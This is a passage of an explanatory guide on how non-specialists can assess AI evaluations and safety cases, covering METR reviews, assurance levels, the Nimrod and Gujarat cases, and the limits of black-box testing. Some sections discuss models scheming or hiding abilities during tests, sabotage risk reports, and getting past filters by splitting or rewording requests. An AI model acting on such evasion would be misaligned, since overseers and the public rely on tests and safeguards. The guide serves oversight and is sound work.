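The entry on publication can change how much weight the report deserves. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected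 the conclusions. A journalist with no technical training can compare these three statements and see that readers could check much less of the November assessment than of the other two.

An evaluator can judge redactions on the public's behalf only if it has seen the original. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks for its March 2026 review and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria.

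Readers should also ask whether the company saw a draft and what changed afterwards. During a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) and Anthropic each revised their documents several times as they exchanged questions and evidence. Such exchanges can correct mistakes but also soften criticism. METR later published both the original and updated versions of its review of the February 2026 report, so anyone can compare them, and it recommended the original.

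The limits of an evaluation are the easiest thing to overlook. METR's reviews of how Anthropic assessed the risks of automated research don't cover whether the same models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a report doesn't mention a risk, a procurement officer should record that risk as untested. According to METR (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Buyers would find an evaluation's limits more easily if evaluators followed a common standard.

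### Levels of assurance and kinds of assessment

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that auditors could communicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the company themselves.

| Level | What the audit requires | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of particular systems, that relies heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
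| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

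Most outside assessments fall short even of AAL-1 because they rely on public information and public products. METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, including extensive internal data and interviews, but it focused on one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover risks across the whole company.

An insurer can ask an auditor which level an audit reached and why. Nobody can yet offer AAL-4, so the auditor should acknowledge that a determined company might have deceived them. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or AIUC, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the scheme.

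Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) classifies outside work by its purpose instead. The Forum is an industry body whose members include leading developers. Its report describes three functions of an outside assessment:

- Confirmation examines the developer's own assessment. The assessor may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure what they should, or review the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
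- Robustness work uses the assessor's own methods, including attempts to get past the safeguards.
- Supplementation gives the developer extra expertise or staff, for instance to design a test in a specialised field.

Outside experts can do different kinds of work, which support very different claims. Rerunning Tern's virology test would check the score but not the questions. Reviewing the questions could show that they test only textbook knowledge, but it wouldn't uncover a programming error that had spoiled the marking. A company that hired a virologist to write the questions could truthfully say that it had "worked with external experts", even if the virologist never checked any of its claims.

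The Forum's report lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own criteria and to change the scope of an audit when problems emerge. That freedom would matter most when a company's results look reassuring, because the company then has little reason to pay for a test that might contradict them.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

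The best evidence on how auditors behave when the audited company chooses and pays them comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this system for two years with the state's regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

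The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to remeasure a random sample of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also linked these auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the remeasurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to see the true figures.

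Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill can't explain the false readings. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the changes, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

The lesson about choice probably applies to AI too, since a developer that selects its own evaluator can avoid one that was too critical last time. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem, and The Decoder reports that the company proposed requiring evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, along with a system for rating and assigning them to prevent "evaluator shopping".

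Other parts of the design are harder to copy. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of those specialise in a single risk. Paying evaluators from a central fund would remove the fee as a source of pressure, but they would still want to keep their access to the models. A regulator could reduce that pressure by making access a legal right.

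The biggest difference is that nobody has an independent instrument for measuring an AI model's risk. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a fixed limit. An outside team can repeat a test of an AI model in much the same way, so back-checks would suit claims about test results. But if a second evaluator disagrees with the conclusion that a model's risk is low, that doesn't prove the first was dishonest.

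### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent, and said Anthropic would adopt the arrangement at once.

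In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators with a badge, a desk and invitations to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to people rather than documents. However, the conversations that inform evaluators can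 also make them sympathetic. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, but there are few evaluators.

The other dispute is about publication. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. According to Krywko, however, Anthropic kept the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right defeats the purpose. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical.

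METR's work so far offers some evidence on both objections. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with its private report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true factor could plausibly be higher than 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A captured evaluator would probably not have published these criticisms, though capture may take longer than a few months.

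Edwards's warning about redactions looks stronger. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more for a given passage. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full reports to boards and sometimes to regulators. A regulator's own experts could then read them and tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

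The comparison with banking is also weak because bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank regulation, made this point to CNBC, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). She said that if companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement resembles an internal compliance department. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among its suggested principles for legislation.

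In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in her own name, questions whether verification should be the main goal. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators' work. Non-experts would benefit indirectly, because published evidence gives other experts something specific to dispute.

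### Whether AI assistants can supply the expertise

An AI assistant is cheaper than a specialist and available immediately. It can explain the terms in a system card, find passages in a long report and suggest questions to ask the company. A user can check much of this work against the pages the assistant cites, but relying on the assistant's judgement is riskier.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether a debate between two models can help a less informed judge. Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but could see the debaters' quotations from it and whether software had confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from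 48% to 76%.

The judges could understand the story but lacked information about it, so a genuine quotation could settle the question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), using weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than advice from a single model that might be arguing for a wrong answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked access to a text, but results on other tasks were mixed.

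In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge controversial claims on subjects such as COVID-19. AI debate improved accuracy by up to about ten percentage points over a single AI adviser. The researchers could look up the answers in that study, but experts have not agreed on an answer for many claims about frontier AI, and the decisive evidence may be inside the company.

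An insurer could test an assistant's judgement before relying on it by giving it pairs of safety arguments that experts have already compared. Suppose the assistant agrees with the experts on 60 of 100 pairs. Random guesses would agree on about 50, and the 95% confidence interval for the assistant's agreement rate is about 50% to 70%, so the assistant might be little better than guessing. An insurer who got that result should not let the assistant decide whether Tern's evidence is sufficient.

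Asking several assistants helps less than it seems to, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong on one set of test questions. As with Goldman's experts, agreement among assistants is weaker evidence if they share sources or habits of reasoning. It may be more useful to ask one assistant to argue for a safety claim and another to argue against it, then check the passages each one cites.

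The problem is worse when the assistant comes from the company under review. A procurement officer who asks Tern to assess Tern's system card is consulting a product whose developer trained it and may have written its standing instructions. The assessment can be biased even if the developer did not intend it. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above other summaries that human readers considered equally good. A model may also adjust its answers to whoever seems to be asking.

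The officer could use a rival developer's assistant, but the rival may benefit from criticism of Tern. Running an openly available model on the buyer's own computers would at least keep Tern's maker from changing the instructions during the review. Whichever assistant the officer uses, a person can confirm a quoted contradiction between two documents, but the officer would still need to check an unsupported statement that the evidence "appears robust".

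## Reading an assurance case without technical training

The procurement officer could check more of Tern's safety claims alone if the developer published a document setting out its reasoning step by step, with the evidence for each step. Engineers call such a document an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the British judge Haddon-Cave (2013) quotes a defence standard under which a safety case covers a given use in a given environment. The environment matters because an argument that a model is safe for 500 employees to use doesn't show that it is safe for the public.

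### Where assurance cases come from

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Regulations made in 1992 then required safety cases for Britain's offshore installations. Britain's armed forces had to produce them for aircraft from September 2002. European railway standards and the international standard for electronics in cars also require them, and regulators increasingly expect them for medical devices (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*).

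Regulators who rely on safety cases usually set a goal and leave the company to show how it has met that goal. This suits a new technology, for which nobody has yet written detailed rules. But someone then has to judge whether each company's argument is any good, which is harder than checking a measurement against a legal limit.

### The parts of a case

A case starts with a top claim, which the company breaks into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as a test report. The argument is the company's reasoning for why the subclaims together establish the top claim. The company should also list its assumptions, the things it takes to be true without proving them.

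A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If a novice grew a dangerous pathogen with Tern's help, that would rebut the claim that Tern is harmless. If the graders of Tern's virology test had used the wrong answer key, that would undercut the claim, because the score would no longer be evidence for it, though Tern might still be harmless.

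Engineers often draw cases as diagrams of boxes and arrows, but a short one fits in a table. Suppose Tern's developer publishes this one.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Tern, as released on 14 June 2026, gives novices no serious help towards making a known biological weapon. |
| Argument | A novice would have to plan the work, obtain materials and carry out the laboratory steps. Tern gives no serious help with any of these, so it gives none overall. |
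| Subclaim 1: planning | Tern does not improve novices' plans. Evidence: in a trial on 12 May 2026, 30 novices using Tern wrote plans that scored no higher than those of 30 novices using a search engine. |
| Subclaim 2: materials | Tern does not help novices obtain materials. Evidence: "Our experts consider this unlikely." |
| Subclaim 3: laboratory work | Tern knows some laboratory methods, but a filter blocks dangerous questions about them. Evidence: on 3 March 2026, the filter blocked 970 of 1,000 such questions to Tern Preview. |
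| Assumption | People can use Tern only through the company's own service, where the filter runs. |
| Known defeater | A user could split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones. Response: "Under investigation." |

The first two subclaims are about a missing capability, and the third is about a safeguard.

### What a lay reader can check

A reader can begin by matching each subclaim to its evidence. The only evidence for subclaim 2 is an opinion from unnamed experts who give no reasons. The argument needs all three subclaims, so this gap leaves its conclusion unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that one unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported too.

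The reader can next check the dates and versions. The developer tested the filter in March on Tern Preview, more than three months before it released Tern. Since the test, the model may have learned new laboratory methods, or the developer may have changed the filter. The developer may also have repeated the test in June and forgotten to update the case, so the reader should ask whether it did.

The reader can compare the stated assumption with public information. If a cloud company also sells access to Tern, the assumption is false, and the filter may not be running there. Unstated assumptions are harder to find. For instance, the trial in May is relevant only if the novices used the version that the developer later released, and the case does not identify which version they used. A careful reader will notice some gaps like this but can't be sure of finding them all.

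The developer deserves credit for publishing the objection about split questions, but marking it "Under investigation" does not answer it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for each objection, with spaces for the part of the case the objection affects, its severity and status, the reviewers and their backgrounds, the response, and any remaining risk. Anyone can see whether the company has left a space blank.

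Finally, the reader can check whether the top claim goes further than the claims and evidence beneath it. The top claim is that Tern gives "no serious help", but the filter let 30 questions through, and the trial covered only written plans. The case never defines "serious". The argument also has a gap, because a little help at each of three stages could add up to serious help. The evidence would support a narrower claim, that Tern did not improve plans in one trial and that its filter blocked 97% of test questions in March. But an insurer could not tell from that claim whether the risk was acceptable.

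### What a lay reader cannot check

Even if the developer fixed all these problems, a lay reader couldn't tell whether the tests were good enough. It takes a biologist to judge whether a written plan's score predicts success in a laboratory, and a statistician to judge whether a trial with 60 people could have detected a modest improvement. Even specialists find it difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability.

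The list of hazards may also be incomplete. Tern's case covers a novice who works through three stages alone. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes developments that could open other routes. AI systems can design proteins that bind to human targets and can help make viruses resistant to treatment, and cloud laboratories let people run automated experiments remotely. The update adds that the evidence on biological risk is limited and contested. A reader who has never heard of cloud laboratories would not notice that the case leaves them out.

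A reader can still ask how the company compiled its list. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues raised this point in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) about a safety case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. A panel of experts had chosen the scenarios to analyse, and they recommended that the case also mention scenarios the panel had rejected and explain why. If Tern's developer did this, another expert could dispute a specific decision to leave a scenario out.

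### Why confidence falls as subclaims accumulate

A realistic case has many more subclaims. Suppose a fuller case for Tern has ten, all of them necessary, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If a safety case depends on ten subclaims and the developer is 95% confident in each, its confidence that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The figure is lowest when no two subclaims could be false together, because the ten doubts of 5% then add up to 50%. It stays at 95% if the subclaims are either all true or all false.

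Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks and tried both multiplying the probabilities and adding up the doubts. Each of the fragment's seven components needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. With ten components, each would need about 99.5%. They thought such confidence would be extremely hard to achieve, especially for claims about future events.

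Safety researchers disagree about whether these calculations mean much. One problem is that the calculations treat the subclaims as independent, while several of Tern's may depend on the same assumption, that the model did not hide its abilities during testing. The doubts about those subclaims would then overlap, and 60% would be too low. But a single discovery could also refute most of the case.

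The 60% is also the probability that the whole argument holds, which is different from the probability that Tern is safe. If Tern is good at finding suppliers, subclaim 2 is false, but novices might still fail because the suppliers refuse to sell to them. A company can also offer two separate arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough. If a reviewer has 80% confidence in each and they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 96%. Multiplying every number in the case would wrongly count the second argument as a weakness.

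The most basic objection to a figure such as 95% confidence is that it is normally someone's judgement, and there is no long record of similar AI safety cases to compare it with. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' proponents had usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

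Some engineers count objections instead of multiplying the probabilities of claims. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved objections, or "defeaters", out of the total, such as 7 out of 9. A lay reader can check this count, but it doesn't show whether the two open objections are trivial or fatal. Multiplying probabilities is still useful as a warning about long chains of necessary claims. When a company relies on such a chain, a board member should ask which claim its staff trust least.

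### How the Nimrod's safety case went wrong

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The aircraft already had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report on the inquiry he led, concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

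The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and it deliberately withheld the number of hazards it had left open. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

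Haddon-Cave added in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base did not help prepare the case, and very few knew it existed.

A lay reader who counted the open hazards in the reports would have found the problem. The ministry's team then assessed those hazards and rated the fire risk "Tolerable". After that, a lay reader would have found a completed entry and needed an engineer to tell them the rating was wrong. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

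Haddon-Cave also warned about diagrams, and had seen some that were several yards long. He cited the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who described diagrams containing a box with the claim that the company has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, and a reference to a separate log. Readers can check the log, which may not fully support the claim. Large documents can distract professional reviewers too. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review, notes that because manual review is difficult, people can focus on a case's presentation and neglect its argument.

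These failures also occurred outside the armed forces. Witnesses at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already complained that operators hired outsiders to write safety cases and that auditors followed paper trails. One former railway inspector said that auditors rarely asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Haddon-Cave wanted the military to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that writers would concentrate on managing dangers and stop assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

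### How many flaws reviewers find

To find out how common bad reasoning is, Greenwell and colleagues had two team members separately read three real safety cases. The team chose cases that people could follow without expert knowledge of the industry, although both readers knew some logic. For the two air-traffic cases, the readers examined only the main diagrams. They then compared notes and agreed on which flaws were real.

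| Safety case | Flaws reader A found | Flaws reader B found | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Managing air traffic across Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Spotting many of the flaws required no knowledge of aviation. In the first case, the writers gave four reasons for believing that the design of a flight crew training programme was valid. Three showed only that someone had specified parts of the programme, which has no bearing on whether the design was good. In the second, the writers argued that Europe's airspace would be safe if each region were safe, without considering aircraft that cross between regions. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition, and Tern's case has the same fault where it treats the three stages separately.

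The readers often noticed different flaws. In the second case, reader B found only four of the ten flaws that reader A found. B found eight flaws in total. If those eight were also 40% of all the flaws, there were about 20, including about six that neither reader found. This rough estimate assumes that every flaw was equally easy to find. If some were hard for everyone, the true number is higher. In the first case, the readers disagreed partly because reader A stopped marking a flaw that kept recurring.

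Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for people without training in logic. One is arguing from ignorance, as when a company claims that no other hazards exist because it has no evidence of any. The argument is much stronger if the company can show that it searched thoroughly and found none. Readers can use the list as a set of questions, but the study examined only the reasoning in these cases, and the quality of an argument doesn't establish whether the system is safe.

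The study did not measure how many flaws a typical reviewer would catch. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers, some of them using the list, would look for fallacious arguments. A similar trial with AI safety cases containing planted flaws could show how many an accountant or procurement officer would miss. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report that very little research has tested whether safety cases work.

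### Confirmation bias and the search for objections

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among her objections. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Hobbs cites research suggesting that this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid.

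Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. The safety consultant Peter Wilkinson disputed this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Comparing industries could not show whether safety cases work, because governments are more likely to require them where the work is already dangerous. Habli and colleagues defend safety cases against some of the other criticisms but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

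The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded with a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It requires the people preparing a case to search systematically for defeaters and record the objections and answers. They can also write a counter-case, which is an argument that the top claim is false. For Tern, they would argue that the model does give novices serious help, citing the 30 questions that got past the filter, the trick of splitting questions and the lack of evidence about materials. If the counter-case looks convincing, the developer has more work to do.

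Bloomfield and Rushby say that competent outside reviewers are a good defence against bias but usually arrive late. By then, a company may have announced a release date and be reluctant to hear bad news. Assurance 2.0 is meant to reduce bias while the company is still writing the case. It can't guarantee that the company looks hard for objections, since staff could fill the record with ones that are easy to answer. A sceptical reader should look for an objection that made the company change the model, add a safeguard or weaken its claim.

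### Safety cases for frontier AI

In 2024, two influential papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, proposed safety cases for frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority that year, and its researchers later wrote templates for them, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

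Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, think this work uses the name without enough of the method. In the cyberattack template, for example, a claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. They also object that AI researchers mostly argue from tests run shortly before release. Aircraft manufacturers run tests too, but their case for safety starts with design decisions and continues until the aircraft is retired. A case covering a model's whole life would also help lay readers, who could check the dated records that earlier decisions leave.

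Anthropic published an early example for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* called it the first time a developer had produced something like a safety case for a model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope, so anyone relying on the report for a newer model should check that scope first. METR also reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

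Google DeepMind's case from the same year concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. As with two separate arguments for one claim, a reviewer who is 80% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 80% confident that it lacks the awareness can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one. But if the reviewer is only 70% confident that severe harm requires both abilities, confidence in the whole argument drops to about 67%.

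Six outside reviewers, including Bloomfield, spent about four months of one person's working time on this case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised its clarity but found important gaps. A patient lay reader could have found several of them:

- Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm".
- It limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
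- It claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm and labelled the support "threat modelling and examples", but gave no worked examples.
- It listed objections to its own argument without explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

Other findings required expertise. The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on them, but only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the abilities that matter in real use. They also tried to weigh the evidence numerically, but decided against publishing figures because the probabilities they needed were too subjective.

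Lay readers can examine the reviewers' argument in the same way. The reviewers cited two failures to show that ordinary oversight can fail. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. But the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure meets that definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the Knight Capital loss doesn't. Both were accidents, so they show that oversight can miss a dangerous change, but not how easily it would miss sabotage.

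The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision or published it only as research. Their verdict is therefore harsher than it would be for an experiment. A developer could remove this uncertainty by stating in one sentence what the case was used for.

Developers' public claims about safeguards are often much shorter than a safety case. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons requests when it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026. That figure could support one subclaim, but a full case would also have to cover which requests Meta tested and what happens when a user keeps trying. If each of 50 reworded requests had an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance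 of at least one success would be about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, the company might close the account, and one answer would not be enough to produce a weapon. Even so, a 98% refusal rate does not by itself establish that the model gives no serious help.

Feakins and colleagues sketch how a developer could argue for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The developer first acknowledges that it can't remove all the dangerous knowledge from the training data. It then trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, and because this doesn't always work, trains it further to reason about safety rules before answering. A named "risk owner" then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more safeguards. A board member reading such a case should look for that person's name, the date of the decision and the reasons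 for it.

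## Claims that cannot be confirmed without model access and expertise

Non-experts cannot confirm some safety claims, however good the documentation is. If Meta published every request behind its 98% refusal rate, a reader could check the arithmetic but still wouldn't know whether the testers had tried hard enough. Whether a model lacks an ability is hard to establish without skilled testers, and claims about how it behaves depend on whether it acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

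Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is a good source of examples. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations.

### When a test finds no dangerous ability

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers' methods for drawing it out were too weak. These methods, called elicitation, can include better prompts, tools, further training, many attempts and worked examples.

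Suppose Tern, the invented model, gets one step of a laboratory plan right in 10% of attempts. A tester who asks once will probably see a failure. If the attempts are independent, a user who asks 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one right answer. That user also has to recognise the right answer, which is one reason elicitation takes knowledge of the subject.

Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the model's performance in several biological tests, so it took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

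The card also includes a recent comparison of scores from two setups of the same test. The Virology Capabilities Test asks virology questions that include images. Anthropic updated its version so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and they may be no more than chance variation, but a reader who ranked the two models by these scores would have reversed their order after the update.

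Anthropic changed the conditions more drastically in a test of RNA sequence design. The models normally had two hours of tool use and one million tokens. In another condition, they had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports on earlier attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because Anthropic changed several conditions at once, the comparison can't show which change helped.

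*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis based on the public card, questions whether the normal condition gave the model enough resources. The model's one million tokens cost $50, while the human participants had two to three hours, which the review values at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that the participants had two to ten times the model's resources. Mythos 5.1 still beat at least 90% of them at predicting how sequences would perform, so the review argues that its true ability may be higher than the test showed. Anyone can follow this budget comparison, but finding out how much a larger budget would raise the score requires rerunning the test.

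Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers. When its science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1, they had to draw on their knowledge of the subject to ask useful questions. So a non-expert who asks a model for dangerous help and gets a useless answer learns almost nothing about what a biologist could get from it.

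Small trials can also miss an ability. The one in Tern's safety case had only 30 novices in each group. If Tern improved plans by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average novice to about the 62nd percentile, a trial of that size would have only about a 21% chance of producing a statistically significant difference. To raise the chance to 80%, the developer would need about 175 people in each group. A biologist would still have to judge whether such an improvement would be dangerous.

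### What querying alone misses

Most outside testers can only send a model questions and read the answers. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that such testing can't support strong conclusions about safety, and that auditors also need access to a model's internals and information about how the company built it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares testing by questions alone to doing biology without a microscope.

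The table combines points from their paper with the more recent work by Charnock and colleagues.

| What the tester gets | What it makes possible | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Finding safeguards that fail | Filters can hide abilities, and usage limits can keep samples too small |
| A version without refusals, and the model's written reasoning | Telling a refusal from a lack of ability | The reasoning may leave out what drove the answer |
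| The probabilities of possible next words | Scores with less random variation | Why the model prefers one word |
| The model's internal activity | Searching for hidden triggers, or altering an internal signal and watching the effect | Whether the researchers have interpreted the signal correctly |
| Permission to train the model further | Finding out whether a little training restores an ability or removes a safeguard | Whether a different training method would do more |
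| Information about training data and methods | Checking whether the model had already seen the test, or had practised for it | Whether the company's account is complete |

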